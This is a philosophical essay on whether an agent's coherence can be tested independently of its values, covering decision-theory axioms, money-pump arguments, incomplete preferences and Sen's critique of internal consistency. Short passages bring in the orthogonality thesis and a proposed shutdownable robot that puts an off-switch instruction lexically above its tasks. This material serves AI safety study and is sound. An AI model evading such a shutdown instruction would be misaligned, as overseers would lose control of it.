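# Can an agent's coherence be judged without judging its values?

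## What it means to call an agent consistent, and what it means to call it good

Philosophers and decision theorists judge agents by their coherence and by their goodness. An agent is coherent, or internally consistent, when its preferences, beliefs, intentions and choices fit together, whatever they are about. It is good when its aims are worth pursuing. Some people do well on one count and badly on the other. Philosophers dispute whether an observer can establish that an agent is coherent without holding any view about what is worth wanting, and whether passing every test of coherence would bring an agent any closer to being good.

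Suppose a poisoner wants her uncle dead. She has chosen a poison that works, worked out the dose, and arranged to be in the house on the right evening. Her beliefs about her uncle's habits are consistent, and no part of her plan defeats any other part. She does very well when judged for coherence and very badly when judged for goodness. Kant made a related point in *On Moral Principles*, an extract from his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), by comparing a poisoner with a physician. He wrote that the rules by which the one kills and the other heals are "of equal value", in that each serves its purpose perfectly. In matters of skill there is "no question whether the end is rational and good". Kant did not think that skill was the whole of reason, and much of the argument about whether coherence can be judged separately from values depends on whether he was right.

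### Structural, substantive and instrumental rationality

The word "rational" covers both kinds of judgment, which causes some confusion. Kiesewetter and Worsnip distinguish them in *Structural Rationality*. Structural rationality is a matter of how attitudes combine. If someone intends to shop for groceries today and believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, but does not intend to get on it, her attitudes clash. We can see this without knowing whether she needs any groceries. Substantive rationality is a matter of responding correctly to the reasons there are. People who call it irrational to stake one's life savings on a horse race usually mean that there are strong reasons against the bet, not that the gambler's attitudes clash. The gambler may be coherent, since coherence here requires only that attitudes do not conflict, not that they support one another.

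Structural judgments have some features that explain why someone would think coherence can be tested without a view about value. The fault typically lies in a combination of attitudes rather than in any single one. Kiesewetter and Worsnip imagine Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will object to the first belief, an anarcho-capitalist will object to the second, and an agnostic will have no opinion, but all of them can agree that Ravi is incoherent. They can agree on this without knowing his circumstances or his evidence, which they would need to know to judge whether someone was sensible to aim at medical school. The verdict is also formal, in that it still holds when at least some of the content of the attitudes is ignored. For example, believing a claim and believing its opposite is incoherent whatever the claim is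 about.

The hedge "at least some" is necessary because most lists of incoherence include akrasia, which is believing that one ought, all things considered, to do something and not intending to do it. To detect akrasia, an observer must recognise a belief about what one ought to do. So the poisoner is incoherent if she believes that she ought to leave her uncle alone and poisons him anyway. An observer who judges her incoherent for this reason relies on her opinion of murder and does not need one of his own.

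Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing effective means to whatever ends one has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives an exact condition for failing at it structurally: one intends an end, believes that one will achieve it only if one intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. The belief has to be about intending the means, because otherwise the condition would also cover unavoidable side effects. Suppose a dentist intends to pull a tooth and believes that she cannot do it without causing pain. She is not incoherent if she does not intend the pain, since she expects the tooth to come out whether she intends the pain or not. She would be incoherent if she did not intend to use her instruments.

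Skill and coherence also differ. A woman who wants a gin and tonic and mixes tonic with petrol, believing the petrol is gin, has fully coherent attitudes but is wrong about what is in the bottle. A poisoner who puts sugar in the tea, thinking it is arsenic, is as coherent as Kant's poisoner but much less likely to kill anyone.

Philosophers came to want a separate notion of structural rationality largely because of agents like these. In 1983, Stephen Darwall opposed an argument that a person's reasons depend on her ends. The argument starts from the claim that it is irrational not to intend what one believes to be the means to one's ends, and infers that a person who fails to intend the means is failing to respond to her reasons. Suppose Jo intends to kill Jay as violently as possible and believes that a cleaver is the most violent way. By this argument, her intention gives her a strong reason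 to use the cleaver, and anyone could create reasons for atrocities by deciding to commit them. Darwall rejected the step from irrationality to reasons. If Jo does not intend to use the cleaver, she breaks a requirement of coherence, but this implies nothing about what she has reason to do.

How Jo can put herself right depends on how one reads that requirement. On the wide-scope reading, which John Broome defends, it only forbids intending the murder without intending to use the cleaver, so she can satisfy it by giving up the murder. On the narrow-scope reading, as long as she intends to kill, she can comply only by intending to use the cleaver. Even the wide-scope reading has an uncomfortable consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes an agent who intends to kill her boss, knows that she ought to drop the plan, and instead decides to poison the office coffee,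 which she believes to be the necessary means. She has done worse by any moral standard and by her own judgment, but she has still repaired a kind of fault, since her means now fit her end.

Philosophers disagree about how the two kinds of rationality are related. T. M. Scanlon, who introduced the term "structural" in this sense in 2007, and Broome both reserve the word "rationality" for the structural kind. In Broome's best-known argument, Lois eats fish that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but it would be odd to call her irrational for eating it. Broome concludes that rationality depends only on what is in the mind, while reasons can also depend on facts outside it. Worsnip holds that both kinds of rationality are genuine and that neither reduces to the other. Kiesewetter holds that structural irrationality is a special case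 of substantive irrationality, because whatever reasons a person has, at least one attitude in an incoherent set must be unsupported. The usual objection is that some incoherent sets contain nothing unsupported. If a trip to the supermarket is merely permissible, and someone soundly believes that she must get on her bike to go, then intending to go is fine and so is not intending to get on the bike, but combining the two with that belief is incoherent.

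This dispute matters less than one might expect to an observer who wants to stay out of arguments about value. Even if Kiesewetter is right, the observer can say that some attitude in the set must be at fault without saying which. The threat to her neutrality comes from a further view. Ralph Wedgwood has defended the claim that the two kinds of rationality are fundamentally the same, because responding to one's evidence is itself a way of making one's mental states cohere. On this view, someone who honestly overrates her evidence that the Orioles will win today's baseball game is incoherent, and nobody could say so without a view of what her evidence supports. Worsnip replies that this stretches the word "incoherent", because her attitudes don't clash as long as she does not see that her evidence is weak. For the purpose of testing, the reply seems right, because a notion of coherence that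 included every mistake about reasons could hardly be tested separately from those mistakes.

### Hume's claim and the view it opposes

The classic statement that no preference is irrational in itself comes from Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argued that reason and passion do not contend for control of a person. He thought most moral philosophy, ancient and modern, was founded on the view that they do, and that people are virtuous only so far as they obey reason. He held that reason only traces abstract relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects, and that neither activity by itself moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and knowing that one thing causes another does not matter to someone who is indifferent to both. Only something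 that could move the will by itself could hold it back against a passion, so reason cannot oppose the passions, and "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argues that a passion cannot be contrary to reason, because to be contrary to reason is to be false, and only what represents something can be false. A passion represents nothing. Being angry no more refers to some other object than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. People may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that will not work, but in both cases the fault is strictly in the belief. Without such a belief, there is nothing for the understanding to correct. Hume therefore holds that it is not "contrary to reason" for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger.

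Hume said the same of choosing one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness, and of preferring what one acknowledges to be one's own lesser good. His claim therefore covers selfless and foolish preferences as well as monstrous ones. It does not imply that the preference about the finger is morally acceptable. Hume traced moral judgment to sentiment, and a person may condemn the preference on that ground as strongly as she likes.

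Hume's section is less satisfactory as an account of instrumental rationality. Broome imagines a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the only escape is through the open window, but sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false belief, yet he is clearly irrational. Because Hume applied the standards of reason only to beliefs, many interpreters think he was a sceptic about practical reason altogether, rather than the founder of the theory that reason is about means.

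That theory comes from Hume's followers. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, divides it into two claims. The first is that anyone who has a reason for an end has some reason for the means to it. The second is that all reasons begin in what the agent happens to want or care about. Only the second puts an agent's ultimate ends beyond rational criticism, since the first is compatible with any view of which ends are worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a button will do it. He ought to press it if reasons come from desires, but presumably not if they come from what is independently valuable. People on both sides can agree that he is coherent in intending to press it.

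Moral rationalists take the opposing position that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so an immoral agent is to that extent irrational. Kant, the most influential modern defender of this view, held that conformity to moral requirements is essential to rational agency (as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*). If he was right, the poisoner's reasoning is flawed as well as her character. Way (2012) points out in *Rationality, instrumental* that if instrumental rationality is all there is to rationality in action, it is not always rational to be moral.

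### Three questions that are easy to run together

Whether an agent's coherence can be judged without judging its values is at least three questions. The first is whether an observer can apply a test of coherence without a theory of value, meaning an account of which outcomes are good or worth choosing. The second is whether an agent that passes the test must have good values, or at least not terrible ones. The third is whether all sufficiently rational or intelligent agents would eventually arrive at morality.

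A modern Humean will probably accept that coherence can be tested without judging values, but deny that a coherent agent must be good. They will likely also accept the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. But a value-free test might still pick out only good agents, and Kant's test comes close to this. In the *Groundwork*, he considers a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he cannot keep. If everyone in difficulties did so, nobody would believe such promises, and the promise itself would become impossible. The test checks for contradiction without relying on a list of good outcomes, but if Kant was right about what it excludes, a good deal of morality follows from it.

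The reverse combination is also possible. Perhaps nobody can work out what an agent wants without first assuming something about what is worth wanting. An observer would then need a theory of value before she could begin, but she might still conclude that a poisoner is coherent. One can also consistently say that the poisoner's attitudes don't conflict today and that enough clear thinking would change them. Someone who believes that able reasoners discover moral truths, and then care about them, will say this.

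If coherence guaranteed good values, and every rational agent were coherent, then every rational agent would have good values. The converse doesn't follow, because even if every rational agent had good values, a coherent agent that wasn't rational might not. If "rational" means responding correctly to all reasons, and some of those are decisive moral reasons, then rational agents are moral almost by definition, and the result reassures no one. The claim that rational agents have good values is interesting only if "rational" means coherent, skilled at choosing means to one's ends, or intelligent.

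### What an observer might presuppose

Anyone who judges an agent's coherence always relies on assumptions. Critics who say that such judgments covertly depend on values may mean quite different things by this.

They may mean that she treats coherence as a norm, something that agents ought to have. Niko Kolodny raised a well-known doubt about this in "Why Be Rational?" (2005). The title's question is pointless when asked about substantive rationality, since nobody needs a further reason to do what there is already most reason to do, but it is a fair question about coherence. Suppose that the poisoner loses her nerve. She still intends her uncle's death and still believes that she must intend to use the poison, but she can no longer bring herself to intend to use it. She is now incoherent. She could become coherent again by recovering her nerve, but it is hard to see what reason she has to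 do that.

Philosophers have argued that we should be coherent because coherence is necessary for being an agent, for governing oneself, or for being intelligible to others. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that each answer faces at least one of two objections: a single lapse need not take away the supposed benefit, or there is not always a reason to have that benefit. Kolodny finds it fetishistic to value coherence for its own sake, since people adopt beliefs because the evidence supports them, not to make their beliefs fit together. He explains the demand for coherence by arguing that incoherent people typically already believe they have conclusive reason to change some attitude, and that the demand gets its force from this belief. His explanation fits akrasia well, but it fits less well when someone holds inconsistent beliefs and has no opinion about her reasons for them.

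Kolodny questions whether incoherence is a fault. His doubt does not show that incoherence is hard to detect or that detecting it requires a view about value. Someone can notice that two clocks show different times without thinking that they should match.

The critics may mean instead that the observer has decided which differences between outcomes matter. She needs some rule about this, because the standard axioms of preference, which forbid circular preferences, among other things, cannot be applied until somebody has settled what the options are. Hubin describes a man who desperately wants the respect of his estranged brother. A psychosurgeon offers to produce it, free of charge, by operating on the brother's brain, and the man refuses. If the outcome is simply "my brother respects me", he has turned down a free means to his own end. Hubin replies that earned respect and implanted respect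 are different outcomes, and that the man only ever wanted the first. On Hubin's rule, the description of an outcome must include everything that affects how much the agent values it for its own sake, so the observer does not have to supply a valuation herself. Another observer might ask which differences it is reasonable to care about, and she would then be relying on at least part of a theory of value. But neither observer has to decide whether it is wrong to operate on the brother without his consent.

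That would be a moral judgment, and it presupposes that some outcomes are morally better than others. An observer needs this third kind of presupposition to call the poisoner wicked, but not to notice that the poisoner has planned to be in two places on the same evening. An accomplice who approved of the murder could notice the conflict just as well.

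## The standard tests of consistent preference and why they ignore what is preferred

Conflicts among preferences can be hard to see, so economists and decision theorists look for them with a short list of conditions called axioms.

The axioms are about lotteries. A lottery assigns probabilities to a finite number of outcomes, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one possible result. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y. If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written X ~ Y. Finally, pX + (1−p)Z is the lottery that leads to X with probability p and to Z otherwise. The four standard axioms are:

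- Completeness: for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equals.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides leaves the preference as it was.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. A small enough chance of the worst lottery does not spoil the best one, and a small enough chance of the best does not redeem the worst.

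The last two axioms are easier to grasp from violations, and Gustafsson (2022) gives an example of each in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Someone prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each option, so she violates independence. Someone else prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but will not accept any chance of sudden death, however small, to get the second bar. He violates continuity. Neither seems foolish, which is one reason people dispute the axioms.

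In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents its preferences. The function assigns a number to each outcome, and X ≽ Y holds exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility as Y. A lottery's expected utility is the average of the numbers for its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent need not calculate expected utilities itself.

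If u represents an agent's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, differing only in the size of a degree and the position of zero. An observer can therefore set the agent's favourite outcome at 1 and its least favourite at 0. The utility of any other outcome is then the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the favourite with probability p and the least favourite otherwise. Neither the size nor the sign of a utility shows whether an outcome is good or bad, because both depend on the choice of a and b.

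### Swapping the outcomes and reversing the order

No axiom refers to any particular outcome, and a short proof shows what follows from this. Let π be any rearrangement of the outcomes, which pairs each outcome o with exactly one outcome π(o). For a lottery X, let πX be the lottery that gives π(o) the probability that X gives o. It makes no difference whether one mixes two lotteries before rearranging the outcomes or afterwards:

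π(pX + (1−p)Z) = pπX + (1−p)πZ

Take an agent that satisfies the axioms, and define a second agent that likes X at least as much as Y exactly when the first likes πX at least as much as πY. The second agent also satisfies the axioms, because if it violated one with the lotteries X, Y and Z, the first would violate the same axiom with πX, πY and πZ. If u represents the first agent's preferences, the function that assigns u(π(o)) to each outcome o represents the second's.

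The axioms also hold after a full reversal, in which the new agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when the old one liked Y at least as much as X. Completeness is symmetric in X and Y, so it still holds. For transitivity, if the new agent ranks X ≽ Y ≽ Z, the old one ranked Z ≽ Y ≽ X and therefore Z ≽ X, which gives the new agent X ≽ Z. For independence, if the new agent strictly prefers X to Y, the old one strictly preferred Y to X, and still did after mixing Z into both, so the new agent prefers the mixture containing X. For continuity, if probabilities p and q satisfy the axiom for the old agent's ranking of Z over Y over X, then 1−q and 1−p satisfy it for the new agent's ranking of X over Y over Z. The new agent's utility function is −u, where u is the old agent's.

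Suppose everyone is helped in outcome A, nothing changes in B, and everyone is harmed in C. A benevolent agent gives these outcomes utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0. The agent must choose between B and a lottery with a 0.3 chance of A and a 0.7 chance of C. The lottery's expected utility is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, which is less than 0.4, so the agent chooses B. The table compares this agent with one that has the utilities of A and C swapped, and with another that has every utility negated and then rescaled so that its favourite outcome is at 1 and its least favourite at 0.

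| Agent | A: everyone helped | B: nothing changes | C: everyone harmed | Lottery: A 0.3, C 0.7 | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | B |
| A and C swapped | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | Lottery |
| Order reversed | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | Lottery |

The last two agents choose a 70 percent chance of harm to everyone over leaving things alone, but they satisfy the axioms as fully as the first agent does. They differ in that the reversed agent would choose B over a 50 percent chance of harm to everyone, while the swapped agent would not.

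An agent fails the test when its preferences contradict each other. Suppose the benevolent agent is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 0.4 chance of A and a 0.6 chance of C, but when offered B or a lottery with a 0.3 chance of A and a 0.7 chance of C, it chooses the lottery. It prefers A to C, so by independence it must prefer the first lottery to the second. By transitivity it must then prefer B to the second lottery, which contradicts its choice. An observer could find this contradiction without knowing what A, B and C are, and would find the same one in a malevolent agent that made the matching choices.

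### The relabelling test

We can therefore test any proposed criterion of coherence by applying it to an agent, swapping some outcomes in the agent's preference order, and applying it again. If any swap changes the verdict, the criterion depends on a view about what is worth preferring. The proof above shows that the four axioms pass this relabelling test.

The criterion "prefer less suffering" fails this test because the benevolent agent meets the criterion and the agent with A and C swapped does not, although their preferences have the same structure. It may be an excellent standard, but anyone who applies it is judging an agent's values. "Prefer more money to less" and "prefer living to dying" also fail, though this is easier to overlook because so few people violate them. Calling a man incoherent merely because he would rather die than lose a dollar relies on an opinion about what life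 is worth. Hume would have looked for a false belief behind the man's preference instead.

A criterion can be neutral about what an agent values and still restrict how the agent values it. Someone who won't accept any chance, however small, of causing a stranger's death for the sake of a convenience violates continuity, and so does someone who won't accept any chance of missing breakfast to save a stranger's life. The axiom is neutral about whether lives matter more than breakfasts, but it excludes the view that one thing matters infinitely more than another, which some moral theories hold.

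Engineers may also want an agent with values of this kind. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes such an agent, a robot that helps a person with various tasks and must switch off when told to. The instruction takes priority over the tasks as the first letter of a word takes priority over the second in a dictionary. No amount of success at the tasks can compensate for evading the instruction, so the robot violates continuity by design.

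### A money pump for circular preferences

Decision theorists often defend the axioms with money pumps, which are series of trades that lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson traces the first one to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey.

In his own version, a dean offers three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because she gets more prestige for slightly less money, but she prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. She holds A. The dean charges her $20 for each swap, and she trades A for C, C for B, and then B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less. If she has $300 in savings, five rounds will use it all up.

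The content of the contracts makes no difference. A poisoner who prefers arsenic to cyanide, cyanide to strychnine and strychnine to arsenic would lose money to her chemist in the same way, even if the chemist didn't know what the poison was for.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that the argument has a serious flaw in this simple form. A candidate who knows that exactly three offers are coming can work out that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would mean ending up with A and less money. She prefers C to that, so she makes the first trade and stops.

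Gustafsson therefore uses a pump that works on people with foresight. The dean again has three offers, and makes each one only if the candidate refuses the one before. In the first, she pays $20 to keep A and end the meeting. The second is a free swap of A for B, and the third is a free swap of A for C. She would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. So refusing the second would leave her with C, and since she prefers B to C, she would accept the second. Refusing the first would then leave her with B. If she would rather keep A and lose $20 than have B, she pays. She knew every offer in advance, and could have kept A for free by refusing all three.

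Anyone who concludes from this that her preferences are at fault has to assume some things about her:

- She minds losing money. Any other currency she cares about would do. If she enjoyed losing money, the dean would have to press $20 on her at each step.
- The items stay the same. Carlsmith, in an essay on why people who do not believe in objective moral truths should bother to make their values systematic, describes someone who pays to swap a circus ticket for an opera ticket, hears that the star is ill, and pays to swap back. Nobody has pumped him, since the opera has become a worse evening. (Which changes make something a different item is a matter of how one describes the options.)
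- Her preferences do not change between offers. Someone who wanted prestige on Monday and money on Tuesday may have paid for two changes of mind.
- She knows what offers are coming, and at each one she considers only what she can still get.

None of these is a moral premise. The first is a fact about what the candidate wants, and an observer can accept it without thinking that money is worth having. The last assumes more than the others, because it excludes people who stick to a plan. A candidate who resolved at the start to refuse every offer, and did so, would leave with contract A and all her money.

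Gustafsson replies that by the third offer she prefers C, and that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference. If she says that she also cares about keeping to her plan, he answers that it is irrational to care about this for its own sake. He admits that this restriction departs from a purely formal theory of rationality. It also fails the relabelling test, because it allows someone to care about prestige for its own sake but not about steadfastness. An observer who needs the restriction to reject her defence is relying on a view, though not a moral one, about what is worth wanting.

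Independence has its own money pump, which works on the woman who preferred the sure $1 million. She holds a ticket that has a two-in-three chance of becoming a coin flip for $3 million and is otherwise worthless. If it becomes the coin flip, someone will offer to swap it for a sure $1 million, unless she pays a small fee now to prevent the offer. She knows she would accept the swap, so without the fee her ticket is in effect a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the ticket as it stands. She therefore pays the fee and ends up with the same ticket and less money.

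For continuity, Gustafsson offers only what he calls almost a money pump. Someone who won't accept any risk of sudden death for a second candy bar will pay the same fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-trillion chance of death. The exploiter has to reduce the risk in return for the money, but the reduction can be as close to nothing as he likes.

### Whether a coherent agent must be able to compare everything

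Completeness is the most disputed axiom. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that defenders of completeness have often pointed out that "people, in the end, make choices". It also reports that in 1954 Savage saw a difficulty in telling indifference from incompleteness, and that Aumann, Bewley and Mandler later denied that rationality requires completeness.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, uses two examples to distinguish indifference from what the paper calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten $1 bills each will prefer the first if an eleventh bill is added to it. If the same person is choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may have no preference, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. She then has a preferential gap, which violates completeness. She would still pick one if she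 had to, but that would not make her indifferent.

A gap seems to leave her open to exploitation, though nothing in her preferences compels her to make the losing trades. Suppose she owns the egg. She may swap it for the album, since she does not prefer the egg, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she does not prefer the album to that either. She would then be a dollar poorer. Gustafsson concedes that a cautious owner would refuse the first trade, because it could lead to something worse than the egg and to nothing she prefers to the egg.

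He argues that this caution can itself be exploited. The owner will get up to four offers, each of them only if she has refused the one before:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

She might accept or refuse the fourth offer. If she refuses the third, she could therefore end up with the album minus $1, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the album. So if she is cautious, she accepts the third. At the second offer, she is then choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and she might take either because she has no preference. If she refuses the first offer, she could therefore end up with the egg minus $2, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. So if she is cautious, she accepts the first offer and pays $1 for an egg she already has.

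Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. An owner who follows it refuses to pay $2 for the egg after refusing to pay $1, and refuses to swap and pay a dollar after refusing to swap for free. She leaves with the egg or the album and pays nothing. Thornley proves that if her strict preferences are transitive, and she knows the offers and reasons backwards from the last one, the policy never requires her to act against a preference.

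Gustafsson considers a similar policy in his book and objects that an option she has already turned down is gone, so it gives her no reason to choose either way now. He may be right that she could rationally drop the policy halfway, but she could also rationally keep it, and then she loses nothing. This is enough for Thornley, who wants to know whether capable artificial agents will have complete preferences, but not for Gustafsson, who wants to show that rationality forbids gaps in preferences.

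No single utility function can represent an agent whose preferences have gaps. Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, for the version of independence that the theorem needs, and for continuity all assume completeness. His money-pump argument against circular strict preferences does not, so the verdict on the candidate with three contracts still holds.

Thornley's title refers to a claim that had circulated among AI safety researchers for about fifteen years. The claim was that, according to certain theorems, any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose strategies it considers worse than others available to it. Thornley checked the cited theorems and found none with that conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, is not about exploitation. A critic replied in the comments with a small theorem showing that if an agent puts a price on every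 switch between two states of the world, and never loses money on a series of switches that returns it to where it started, then its preferences cannot be circular. The critic acknowledged that this assumes completeness, since an agent with a price for every switch can already compare any two states. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences and does not show that the agent maximises expected utility. The two ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

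Another objection is that Thornley's policy in effect restores completeness. An owner who has resolved always to take the album over the egg minus a dollar behaves like someone who prefers the album. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turned the policy into a formal rule for choosing among plans and proved that agents who follow it avoid both forced and merely permitted losses, including under uncertainty. He also found that when an agent does not know what choices lie ahead, the gaps in its preferences close only if new options appear, and even then there is a permanent limit on how many can close.

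For cases where the agent does know, Petersen uses the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off for the water. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that, on this account, all the gaps in the agent's preferences close at the first step. This seems a fair description of the mule's behaviour, but the mule still has no preference for hay.

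Petersen's agents satisfy a weaker condition than transitivity and completeness together. Their preferences contain no cycle in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next. An agent meets this condition exactly when one could fill the gaps in its preferences to produce a complete and transitive ranking. The condition passes the relabelling test, so an observer who doubts completeness can use it without adopting any view about values.

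Giving up completeness has its own drawbacks. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that if an agent's preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, independence conflicts with a plausible principle, negative dominance. Under this principle, one lottery can be better than another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second.

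Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use the same principle, negative dominance, to argue that any two outcomes can be compared as better, worse or equally good. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, even if the artist's is slightly improved. In one lottery, a fair coin decides which of two people becomes an artist and which a banker. In a second, both become slightly better-off artists on heads and bankers on tails. Each person has better prospects in the second lottery, which replaces an even chance of the artist's life with an even chance of the improved one. But if the lives are incomparable, no possible result of either lottery is comparable with any possible result of the other, so by negative dominance neither lottery is better. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that the lives are comparable.

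This argument relies on the premise that what is better for each person affected is better overall. The agent that wanted everyone harmed would reject that premise as a guide to its own preferences without contradicting itself. The argument is therefore about which outcomes are better and does not show that a coherent agent must have complete preferences.

### Whether avoiding money pumps is a reason to be coherent

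Carlsmith used to like the argument that coherence is worth having because incoherent people waste money, but he now likes it less. His main example is a circular ranking that many people find in their own views about population. They think a world improves if everyone in it becomes happier and extra people with lives worth living join them, and improves again if the same people have more total happiness, shared more equally. Repeating these steps leads from a small, very happy population to an enormous one whose members are barely happy, yet those who accept each step think the last world is worse than the first.

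Someone with these preferences could in principle pay for a series of swaps that returns her to the world she started with. Carlsmith doubts that this will happen to her often, and if she foresees it, she can pick one world and stick with it. He does not accept Gustafsson's view that keeping such a commitment is irrational.

He also denies that an agent can become coherent without giving anything up. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and loses a dollar by trading around the circle. To keep the dollar, she has to refuse one of the trades and give up the preference behind it. She may care about each of these preferences more than she cares about a dollar. Telling her that she would get more utility by being coherent does not help, because she does not yet have a utility function, and she could become any of several coherent agents that want different things.

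Gustafsson can answer the point about frequency, because he claims that circular preferences are irrational, not that they are expensive. He thinks that someone's rationality cannot depend on the luck of never meeting an exploiter. But this answer will not persuade someone who asks, as Kolodny did, why she should mind being irrational. Her question is about whether to change her circular preferences, and an observer can detect them without answering it.

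Carlsmith thinks there are better arguments for transitivity, including one that does not involve money. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery gives her apples or pears with equal chances, and another gives her oranges or grapes with equal chances. The first lottery seems better because she prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes. But the second seems better too, because she prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears. If she always prefers a lottery in which each result is replaced by one she likes more, she has to choose each lottery over the other, which is impossible. She can avoid this by giving up that principle about lotteries, but Carlsmith expects that someone who tried to live with circular preferences would have to give up many more principles like it.

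## Describing the options: when a change of choice counts as an inconsistency

Before an observer can apply the axioms to a person's choices, she has to list the options herself, and how she describes them can determine whether she finds an inconsistency.

Suppose a person picks an apple when she can have an apple or a pear, but picks the pear when she can also have an orange. She has violated what economists call contraction consistency, or property α, which requires that if she chooses an option from a menu, she still chooses it after other options are removed. Anyone who ranks the options and takes the best one satisfies this condition, because an option that is at least as good as everything on the full menu is at least as good as everything on the shortened one. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, calls it the weakest of the classical conditions on choice and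 finds it hard to reject.

### The guest who leaves the last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that a sensible person can violate internal consistency. In his example, a dinner guest finds one apple in the fruit basket. She could take the apple (y), but she takes nothing (x) because taking the last one would be rude. If the basket had held a second apple (z), she would have taken y. So she picks x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}, and nobody who knew about her manners would call her confused.

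Sen concluded that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused". In his view, nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, counted independence among the conditions of internal consistency. He accepted that economists have practical reasons to keep using such conditions, but thought any defence of them would fail without an outside reference.

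The values that explain the polite guest's choices are her own, so an observer can judge her coherence without a theory of value. Suppose another guest dislikes apples and takes one only when it is the last, so that the next person has to go without. He takes the apple from a basket of one and nothing from a basket of two. His choices also violate contraction consistency, and an observer who knows about his spite can make sense of them as easily as the polite guest's. The observer has to know what each guest cares about, but doesn't have to decide which of them is the better guest.

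### Describing the conflict away

One reply to Sen is that the guest was consistent and Sen described her options badly. Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, discusses another of Sen's characters, who always takes the second-largest piece of cake. If there is a small piece and a medium one, she takes the small one. If there is also a large piece, she takes the medium one. Neumann argues that the description "the medium piece" leaves out the feature she chooses by. If we describe each piece by its rank in size, she takes the second-largest every time. She may want that piece because of a norm, but its rank in size is a fact about the cake.

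Baccelli redescribes the cake in the same way and points out that contraction consistency still rules out some combinations of choices. The short menu now consists of the largest piece and the second-largest, and the long menu adds a third piece. Someone who took the second-largest from the long menu and the largest from the short one would violate the condition.

Redescription works less neatly for the apple. If we distinguish taking the last apple from taking an apple that leaves another behind, the short menu contains an option that is not on the long one, and the condition no longer applies to the two menus. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, complain that rescues of this sort are trivial. They want a redescription that, together with the axiom, lets us derive what the guest does, and it is not enough for them that the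 axiom no longer covers her case.

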